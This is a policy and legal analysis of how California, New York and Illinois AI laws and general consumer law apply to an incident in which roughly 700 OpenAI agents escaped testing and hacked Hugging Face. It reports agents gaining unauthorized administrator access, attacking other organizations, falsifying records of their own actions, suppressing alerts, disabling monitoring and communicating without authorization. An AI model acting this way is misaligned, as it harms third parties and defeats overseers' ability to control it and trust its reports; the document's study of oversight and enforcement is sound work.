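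Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the California State Assembly's background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

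Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on July 16, without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's. The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on July 19, connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, and publicly disclosed the connection the next day.

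### Applying the definition to the attack

The agents took limited private data and some credentials from Hugging Face, but they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Those facts rule out model theft, catastrophe and loss of control, and reaching that conclusion takes no technical skill.

Whether the attack counts as deception is harder to decide. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it might meet some of the elements but doubted that it met all of them. They noted that the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

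Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small, successful falsifications. In the cases they saw, however, the agents reasoned only about fooling the test's automated scorer, not about fooling people.

OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring, and that the agents were cheating on an exam. An attorney general could answer that OpenAI's staff rely on those transcripts to see what agents have done, so a false entry misleads them whatever the agent intended. The statute covers deception "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which suggests that purpose matters and favors OpenAI. The agents also got around restrictions that were clearly controls, but the state would have to show that they used deception to do so.

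The exception for evaluations is a weaker defense than early coverage suggested. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but it excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the exception arguably does not apply. The exception is even harder to apply to the agents' activity in May, which took place during training.

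Arnold and Llerena consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy, because an attack with limited losses falls far short of mass injury or billion-dollar damage. The objection is fair, but the statutory definition of catastrophic risk lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. Both happened here, though without harm on that scale. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot". The statute gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk, and a court would probably need expert witnesses to help it choose one.

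An event also counts as a critical safety incident only if a frontier model caused it. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal model "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. That suggests the model exceeded the threshold of 10^26 training operations, but the state would have to ask OpenAI for the figure.

An attorney general could make a respectable argument that OpenAI should have reported the attack, but would have no better than an even chance of winning.

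### What Cal OES told the legislature

Lawmakers questioned representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic at a joint hearing of two California Assembly committees on August 10, according to the Daily Journal's *California lawmakers press OpenAI, Anthropic on AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told the lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

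This was a firm answer, given that OpenAI's full technical report and the findings about falsified records came out 16 days later. Cal OES may have had private information, since OpenAI had told reporters that it was in contact with government authorities. The Assembly's background paper probably did not lead to closer questions. It summarized SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception, the only category that might have applied.

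Snow's answer does not bind the attorney general, who decides whether to sue. But if the state ever accused OpenAI of breaking the reporting rule, OpenAI would quote Snow's answer. The lawsuit California filed in November is based on other laws.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, made a more general complaint at the hearing: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She added that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. If Cal OES received no reports, it could not tell from that alone whether developers had no reportable incidents or had wrongly failed to report them.

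After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment. Meta also disclosed unauthorized access by its systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these events.

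Anthropic found its incidents only through a later review. If the duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident, a less careful company has a reason not to look. KQED noted that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that did not disclose it.

### A narrow definition or a lack of skill

The Hugging Face case mainly shows that the definition of a safety incident is too narrow, not that states lack the expertise to enforce their laws. Even if Cal OES had employed 20 model evaluators in July, OpenAI's reading of the law would still not have required the company to file a report, and the evaluators would have learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement like everyone else.

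If the law had required a report whenever a developer's model entered another company's systems without permission, OpenAI would have had to file one. Even if Cal OES had no evaluators, an ordinary cybersecurity investigator could have confirmed the intrusion from Hugging Face's logs. Nobody would have had to decide whether the agents were deceptive or how much catastrophic risk had increased.

Expertise still mattered, though less. Someone who understood how developers monitor their agents might have asked OpenAI about falsified records before the state took a position on the deception category. The definition also creates much of the need for expertise. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or increased risk until they have more information, which a report is supposed to provide.

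### The same facts in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois kept California's definition of an incident but changed the reporting deadline. In negotiations over New York's RAISE Act, Governor Hochul proposed California's 15-day deadline and would have required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislative leaders secured a 72-hour deadline and a lower standard of certainty.

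Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report a safety incident, counted from when it determines that one has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly adopted only the reasonable-belief test. Illinois's version is slightly stronger, because a developer in New York might argue that the word "or" lets it wait until it has made a formal determination. The more sensible reading is that the 72 hours start at whichever comes first, but New York's regulators should say so in a rule.

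Reasonable belief is an objective test, so a company that has the relevant facts cannot delay reporting just because its staff failed to draw the obvious conclusion. The table shows how much this could have mattered if the events at OpenAI had met the definition of a safety incident and the New York and Illinois laws had already been in force.

| Possible start of the clock | What OpenAI knew | 15 days end | 72 hours end |
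|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert had led responders to the agents' message board | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 5 | The agents' activity had caused an outage, and the company had opened a security incident | July 20 | July 8 |
| July 20 | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | August 4 | July 23 |

If the reporting period had started on June 27 or July 5, a 72-hour deadline would have passed before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and a 15-day deadline would have passed during or after the attack. Under the three laws, the agency that receives a report cannot order a developer to stop an evaluation, but with an early report it could have asked questions or warned other companies.

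The lower standard of certainty would not have settled the case, however. A developer must reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so it still needs grounds to believe that the event involved deception and materially increased catastrophic risk. In late June and early July, the attack on Hugging Face had not yet begun, and the company could have argued that it had found only a broken internal service and some cheating on tests. New York and Illinois will therefore get reports sooner when an incident clearly qualifies, but they may get no more reports than California does when the meaning of the definition is disputed.

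### What the receiving agency does with a report

Once a report arrives, the agency has to decide how serious and urgent it is, who else needs to know, and what to ask next. For a report on the Hugging Face attack, officials would have wanted to know whether the model was still running, whether it still had access to anyone's systems, and whether other developers' models could do the same. Arnold and Llerena list further questions, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and when it planned to restart testing.

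The report would answer few of these questions. It must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more "may" amend its report but does not have to. New York can ask for more by regulation. Cal OES has no comparable power and would depend on the company's cooperation or on an investigation by the attorney general.

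California runs its reporting portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that coordinates the state's response to cyber threats. The center is well suited to handle reports of stolen credentials and compromised servers. It already shares threat information with federal agencies, local governments and companies, so it could have recognized much of the Hugging Face attack as a familiar kind of intrusion. It is less clearly suited to handle a report that a model had concealed its reasoning from the software that monitors it, because an official might not be able to tell whether the report described an odd lab result or a serious change in what the model could do.

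California was still working out these procedures late in the year. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, listed the triage of incident information among the choices the state faced as implementation began. The report also said that California would have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

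At present, an agency can give each report close attention because there should be very few. If the law covered more events, the agency would receive reports of many minor events along with the serious ones, and someone would have to tell them apart.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, whether or not anything has met the definition of an incident. These summaries can cover models that the public has never seen and problems that have not yet hurt anyone.

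Quarterly summaries seem well suited to revealing the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI looked back at a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that unauthorized communication between agents had increased during the run, as had probing of the systems around them. A technically informed official who saw those trends in a quarterly summary would have had good reason to ask about them.

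But a developer only has to summarize the assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has an incentive to do less assessment if a reporting duty applies only when it assesses a risk and the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment. That incentive is limited here because a large developer's framework must explain how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company that ignored its own procedure would break the law, though it could still write an undemanding one. In any case, OpenAI did most of the relevant analysis after the attack, with monitoring methods it had improved using hindsight, so a summary at the end of June might have contained little of it.

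The summaries may also stay with the agency that receives them. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports to other parts of government, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. Cal OES must let only people with "a specific need to know" see the summaries. Illinois has similar rules. New York lets its office share the summaries with other government bodies and tells it to consider sending them to the attorney general.

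Arnold and Llerena criticize the restrictions because these summaries are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security. Developers will write more candidly if they do not expect competitors or hackers to read the summaries, which is a reason to control how officials share them. But it is hard to see why the attorney general should be able to receive an incident report more easily than a warning that an incident is likely.

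California's annual report will not supply the missing information, because it is required to cover only the critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, not the summaries. If nobody has reported a qualifying incident, the report may be nearly empty even after a year in which AI agents broke into several organizations.

### Proposals to widen the law

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to amend SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

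OpenAI proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This would considerably improve on the current definition because it doesn't require injury, deception or an estimate of catastrophic risk, and an ordinary investigator could often establish the facts. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

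However, the proposal concerns harm to third parties, so it might not cover agents that communicate in secret or take over the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did before and after the attack. These are the events the state would most want to hear about early. Coverage would depend largely on whether "could" included conduct inside the company that might later spread outside it.

Some observers distrusted OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said that monitoring requirements could create a "moat" around established companies by raising costs for smaller ones. He added that the rules might still be necessary. His objection would be weak if the amendment kept SB 53's computing threshold, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably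 afford to monitor it.

Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI and make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no one is hurt. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. To keep this manageable, they suggest a brief initial notice with details later, periodic reports for less urgent events, and rulemaking power for an agency to adjust the list of reportable events.

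Their approach would give the government much more information, but some of its triggers, such as whether a result was unexpected, would still leave the first decision to the developer. Staff who have watched models cheat for months may no longer find it surprising. A better law would combine a general duty of this kind with a short list of events that leave little room for judgment, such as a model reaching the internet after its developer blocked access, or entering a system without permission. Officials could enforce the list with logs and testimony, and use the broader reports to learn what to add to it.

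A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow trigger, telling Mission Local that the law does not aim to capture "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, and there is a good practical argument for the limit, since an agency that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss the one that matters, and engineers trying to contain an attack should not have to do paperwork. But few people were asking for a report on every minor incident. A law could leave out routine security problems and still cover events like the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents acted without human direction against another company.

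OpenAI requested the amendment in the last days of the legislative session, and it does not appear to have passed. The California State Assembly held its *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* on October 27, and lawmakers were still calling for "comprehensive" safeguards the next day, as Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. New York may be able to act sooner. Its DFS office can't rewrite the statutory definition, but it could use its rulemaking power to explain what counts as deception or increased risk.

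## What an attorney general can do with investigators and lawyers

California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face three months after Cal OES told lawmakers that OpenAI did not have to report it. Attorney General Rob Bonta could sue because his office's powers long predate SB 53 and don't depend on how that law defines a critical safety incident.

### Getting information out of a company

Many investigations begin with a request that the company is free to refuse. After the attack, a coalition of attorneys general called on OpenAI to explain itself, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

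An investigative subpoena can require a company to produce documents, answer written questions or send witnesses to testify under oath. California's attorney general can issue one before he files a lawsuit, and he doesn't need evidence that the company broke the law. The questions only have to be reasonably relevant to something his office has authority to investigate. If the company doesn't comply, he has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and the company can argue that the subpoena is too broad.

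An attorney general can investigate before anyone is hurt. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on its advertising, its use of consumer and health data, and how ChatGPT treats minors and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Tom's Hardware (2026) described the subpoenas as an apparent attempt to gather information, not a formal accusation. Joint investigations also let a small state share a large state's lawyers and experts.

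A broadly worded document demand makes it harder for a company to withhold a document on a technicality, but it doesn't help a lawyer who doesn't know which records exist. In a subpoena to OpenAI, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined "relating to" as "relevant in any way to the subject matter" and added a long list of examples. Even with that definition, a lawyer who asks a developer for its "incident reports" may get a few polished summaries, when the useful evidence is in the agents' transcripts, the alerts from monitoring software and the settings of the test environment. Someone who has worked with AI agents could help the lawyer write a better request in an afternoon.

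Testimony fills in what documents leave out. In the OpenAI case, an investigator would want to question the on-call staff who found the agents' message board in late June and let the evaluation continue. The investigator would ask what they thought the agents were doing and whom they told. These are ordinary questions for a trial lawyer, but a witness may evade them with jargon unless someone on the state's side understands the answers.

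The state can hire an expert to advise it privately before a lawsuit on what to ask for and what the answers mean, and to testify once the suit is filed. Experts may be harder to find than to pay for, because many of the people who know how to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them or take contracts from those companies.

Once the state has sued, it can use discovery, which requires each side to give the other relevant evidence. California's discovery rules allow a party to inspect, test or sample electronic information held by the other side. A model's weights are electronic information, so the state could ask to have its own expert test a model, even though SB 53 gives no agency an explicit right to do so. OpenAI would surely object that testing would endanger its trade secrets and security, and a judge might restrict the tests or refuse them. Still, discovery is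 probably the state's best legal route to testing an unreleased model against the developer's wishes.

| Tool | When the state can use it | Technical help it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | At any time | Little |
| Subpoena for documents | Before a lawsuit | Someone who knows what records a developer keeps |
| Testimony under oath | Before or during a lawsuit | Someone to suggest follow-up questions |
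| Hired expert | Before a lawsuit as an adviser, during it as a witness | Enough knowledge to choose the right person |
| Inspection or testing of a model | During a lawsuit, if the judge allows it | People who can run evaluations |
| Injunction | During or after a lawsuit, over past or threatened violations | Someone to write precise terms |
| Penalties | After the state proves a past violation | Depends on the violation |
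| Settlement with a monitor | Whenever the company agrees | A monitor who can check technical promises |

Unlike a penalty, a settlement can commit a company to changing specific practices. An independent monitor, usually paid by the company, reports on whether it has done so. A later breach is also easier to punish, because the state only has to prove that the company broke the settlement. Facebook agreed to regular outside privacy assessments in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that became final in 2012. The commission later accused it of violating that settlement, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. But the violations went on for years despite the assessments.

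### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His office announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta served the subpoena on September 30 and alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

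An attorney general in this position can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, or can sue and demand the same records in discovery. Bonta sued on November 16, less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which draws on reports by the BBC and the Guardian.

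One of the two laws cited in the caption of the California Attorney General's complaint is section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, known as the Unfair Competition Law. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state can use it even when no competitor is involved. To show that a practice is fraudulent under this law, the state has to prove that it was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said.

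Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is roughly a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Traditional examples include polluted water and blocked roads. Bonta argues that testing dangerous models without adequate protection threatens anyone who uses an internet-connected computer.

The caption doesn't list SB 53, so the state does not appear to be seeking that law's $1 million penalties. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of almost any other law, and that other law often appears only in the body of a complaint. If OpenAI had broken SB 53, for example, the state could plead that breach as the unlawful practice. But Bonta doesn't mention SB 53 in the complaint's introduction,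 and neither do the news accounts that summarize the later pages. Nothing public suggests that the case depends on it.

The choice makes sense because Cal OES had already taken the position that the attack was not reportable, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the safety framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers any misleading statement about security and has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith defense. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties, while the older laws let a court order a company to change what it does.

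One of Bonta's allegations, according to Headwaters Wire, is that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. This closely resembles an SB 53 violation. Under SB 53, OpenAI could answer that by then it was bound by a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. That answer is much weaker against a charge of deceiving the public, because a promise can mislead people whichever document contains it.

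The complaint also goes further than SB 53 because Bonta is asking a court to treat inadequate safeguards as a violation in themselves, under laws with no provisions on AI.

### Where the evidence came from

Bonta makes all the factual allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff has reason to believe but doesn't know first-hand. The Florida Attorney General's Office did much the same in a June lawsuit against OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, claiming personal knowledge only of the company's public statements. This wording is normal at this stage because the plaintiff has not yet seen most of the defendant's records.

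The origin of most of California's evidence is fairly clear from what OpenAI and others had published by November.

| Allegation | Main source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days | Hugging Face's records, OpenAI's disclosures and the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues |
| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before | OpenAI's own account of May, June and July |
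| Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's statement to the attorney general |
| Agents attacked other organizations, including foreign government databases | OpenAI and third parties |
| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | A report by OpenAI in October |
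| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | OpenAI's promises, compared with its later disclosures |
| OpenAI valued growth above safety | No specific source in the complaint's introduction; internal records or testimony would be the natural proof |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | The attorney general's own correspondence |

None of this evidence required the state to run a model evaluation. Lawyers could assemble nearly all of it by reading, and most of what they read came from OpenAI. Even Wijk and colleagues, who worked independently, studied transcripts of OpenAI's agents. Bonta also cited research that OpenAI published in November, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

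In its case against OpenAI, the state depends on the company for information about the incidents. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, the company disclosed only 28 of the incidents. Without details of the other 50 or more, the state can't tell whether they were serious break-ins or brief lapses that harmed nobody. It also can't tell whether OpenAI counted every incident it should have.

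Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, he has none of the internal messages that would show what OpenAI's managers knew. He would need them to prove the most serious charge in the complaint, that OpenAI "knowingly" developed dangerous models without safeguards. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't require him to prove knowledge, but a judge would consider it in setting a penalty.

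At least one fact is already open to dispute. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its published timeline, OpenAI instead attributes the discovery to an internal security alert. The two accounts might be compatible if the companies were in contact at the time, and investigators should be able to settle the question from their messages, without technical analysis.

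### What the state wants and how OpenAI has answered

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the nuisance and give up profits from the conduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The claim for profits may recover little, because OpenAI did not plan to release the research models involved in the attack, so they may have earned nothing directly.

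Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. That last claim contradicts Bonta's account of the subpoenas.

OpenAI could argue that its precautions were reasonable if they were normal for the industry. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or restrain the models with written instructions. Bonta can answer that an entire industry may be careless. A judge would probably need expert testimony to decide between these arguments,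 so the state's lack of technical staff could start to weaken its case at this point.

The remedy raises a similar difficulty. An order to "use adequate safeguards" would be too vague to enforce. The order has to specify which systems OpenAI must isolate, which alerts must stop an evaluation and how quickly a person must respond, and someone has to check that OpenAI complies. If the state writes these terms without expert help, OpenAI's engineers will understand the gaps in them far better than the state does.

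The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". The lawsuit is at an early stage. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's answer was not yet due in early December, and no ruling on the allegations had come to light.

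According to Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, OpenAI announced on the day of the lawsuit that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. The company must have arranged this before the state filed its complaint. It might have done so because of the investigation, the attack or both.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

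California has a legal power over OpenAI that most states lack. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California law requires a charity to use its assets for its charitable purpose. A petition from the San Francisco Foundation, which accused OpenAI of violating this rule, cites court decisions that both authorize and require the attorney general to protect such assets. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy Attorney General Rob Bonta when it wanted to restructure its business in 2025.

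California's attorney general cleared OpenAI's restructuring after the company signed a binding agreement, according to Shopifreaks' summary of POLITICO's reporting. In the agreement, OpenAI made security commitments, including a promise that an internal committee would review the safety and security of each model. Delaware's attorney general also reviewed the restructuring, because OpenAI is incorporated there. New York and Illinois have no comparable agreement with OpenAI.

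The agreement gives Bonta specific promises to enforce. He could, for example, use minutes and emails to find out whether the committee had reviewed the research models behind the July attack. If it had, they would also show what OpenAI's most senior safety overseers knew about those models. If it hadn't, OpenAI would have to explain why "each model" excluded the ones it tested with reduced safeguards.

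OpenAI's plan to go public adds to the pressure. eWeek reported in June that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion. A dispute over whether OpenAI is honoring the terms of its restructuring would worry investors more than any fine in SB 53. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has urged Bonta to revisit the agreement before a listing and to examine whether OpenAI has kept its commitments.

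So far, however, Bonta has not visibly used this power in court. The caption of his complaint names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant but doesn't cite charity law. The agreement also covers only OpenAI. Google, Meta and Anthropic were never charities, so California cannot use the same method on them, and legislators shouldn't count on another developer having a history like OpenAI's.

### How much a penalty deters

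A simple way to estimate deterrence is to multiply the fine by the chance that the company will have to pay it. Suppose a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, just enough to approach the threshold for the heaviest duties, is tempted to skip a round of tests that it promised in its safety framework. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the state will find out and win in court. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million for one violation, so the most that the company can expect to lose is:

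0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

That is 0.02 percent of the company's yearly revenue, or less than two hours' worth. The company takes in about $1.4 million a day. If skipping the tests were worth one day's revenue, the company would profit even if the state were certain to catch it.

The penalty cap limits the value of technical staff, because evaluators can raise the chance of detecting and proving a violation but not the cap. If they tripled that chance to 30 percent, the expected penalty would rise to only $300,000, unless a court counted each skipped test as a separate violation.

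The Unfair Competition Law has a much smaller fine, $2,500 per violation, but no limit on the total, so the total depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation. The table applies several possible counts to OpenAI's two defendants and keeps the assumed 10 percent chance. The last count is hypothetical.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants | Expected penalty at 10 percent |
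|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million | $350,000 |
| Each hacking action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million | $8.8 million |
| Each Californian who received a misleading promise | 1 million | $5 billion | $500 million |

If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, OpenAI would owe less under the older law than a single maximum penalty under SB 53. Counting each agent or each hacking action would produce a higher total but is hard to defend, because the law penalizes a company's business practices, and an agent's individual actions are not obviously practices of the company.

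Counting misleading statements is more promising for the state. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication separately and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum. OpenAI's safety promises are different from sales brochures, and many customers may never have read them, so the state would need evidence of how many people they reached. Even so, a possible nine-figure penalty gives a company a reason to settle that SB 53 doesn't.

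Better detection therefore raises the expected cost of a violation much more under the older law than under SB 53. If the likely penalty under the older law were $100 million, raising the chance of success from 10 to 30 percent would add $20 million to that expected cost. The same improvement would add $200,000 under SB 53's cap.

The calculation leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the risk that a court will interfere with how a company trains its models. For a company preparing to sell shares, these probably matter more than the fine. They are also much harder to predict, and a company that expects to keep its violations secret may discount all of them.

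### Is general consumer law enough?

Some people who oppose special laws for AI argue that existing laws already cover it. The California Attorney General's Office gave them some support in 2025, when it issued two legal advisories reminding companies that existing state laws apply to AI. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is stronger support, because he needed no new law to investigate the company, sue it or ask a court to change its conduct. Florida sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT under state consumer and nuisance law, along with claims such as negligence, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Laws general enough to cover both a chatbot's advice to teenagers and a cyberattack by hundreds of agents have an advantage in a field that changes this quickly.

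Private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. On November 12, four days before the state sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over autonomous cyberattacks and similar events, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law and must show that they lost money or property themselves, but they can ask a judge to order changes at all five companies.

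The best reply is that enforcement under general law comes late. A court can stop threatened violations, but someone first has to know about the threat. In this case the agents first reached the internet in May and attacked Hugging Face in July, and the state sued in November. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1, Headwaters Wire reports, citing the complaint. The company made both decisions while the state was still trying to get documents. A better-staffed attorney general might have moved faster in the autumn, but could hardly have acted in June on events that nobody had reported.

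The attack also made the state's case much easier to prove, because a lawyer can point to agents breaking out of a test environment and into another company as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. If no agent had escaped, the state would have needed an expert to show the same weakness, and probably access to the environment as well. An attorney general without technical help will tend to bring cases after an attack and miss cases that could prevent one.

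Enforcing general law also depends heavily on what companies admit. The nonprofits cite news reports to describe the wider problem, including ones about an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. California relies on OpenAI's reports and its partial answers to subpoenas. A developer that investigated and published less would have given both sets of plaintiffs less to use. The state could weaken this bad incentive by seeking lower penalties when a company finds and discloses its own failures promptly, and higher ones when it conceals them.

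SB 53 partly addresses this weakness by requiring every large frontier developer in California to say publicly how it tests and secures its models, so a company can't avoid a charge of deception by promising nothing. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework before any law required it to, but a more secretive competitor might not have. Under either law, the attorney general can compare a company's statements with its conduct. He still needs reliable information about that conduct, from records the company would prefer not to hand over, people willing to talk, or someone independent who has examined the company's work from the inside.

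## Independent audits: what Illinois requires and what an auditor can establish

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. The law firm Cooley points out that neither California's SB 53 nor the final version of New York's RAISE Act requires this. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 to satisfy opponents, and New York's legislators removed one from an earlier version of the RAISE Act.

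In its case against OpenAI, California lacks an account of what happened inside the company from someone who has read the records and doesn't work there. An auditor could provide one, but how useful it is depends on what the auditor set out to check.

### Three different jobs

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above 60 percent. A compliance auditor checks whether the company ran the test and held back the models that scored too high. Someone judging the framework's adequacy asks whether 60 percent is a sensible limit and whether the test measures the danger. A model evaluator tests the model and reports their own score.

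A company can pass one of these kinds of audit and fail another. If the developer had set its limit at 95 percent and kept to it, a compliance auditor would have nothing to report, even if the models were dangerous. If it had skipped the test on a small, harmless model, it would have broken its promise without endangering anyone. A model evaluator might find that a model is safe without learning whether the company followed its own procedure.

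*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more broadly than Illinois does, to mean a combination of all three. It calls for outsiders with deep access to non-public information to verify a company's claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

### What the Illinois statute requires

The Illinois General Assembly asks the auditor to check compliance with one section of its act. That section contains the duties to publish and follow a safety framework, to issue transparency reports, to send the state summaries of internal use, and to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. (Cooley's summary describes the audit as covering the whole act, which is broader than the text.)

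The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section of the law, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. This is a strange omission, because officials have no easy way to discover incidents that a developer has decided not to report. The auditor can still check indirectly, by looking at whether staff followed the incident procedure in the company's framework.

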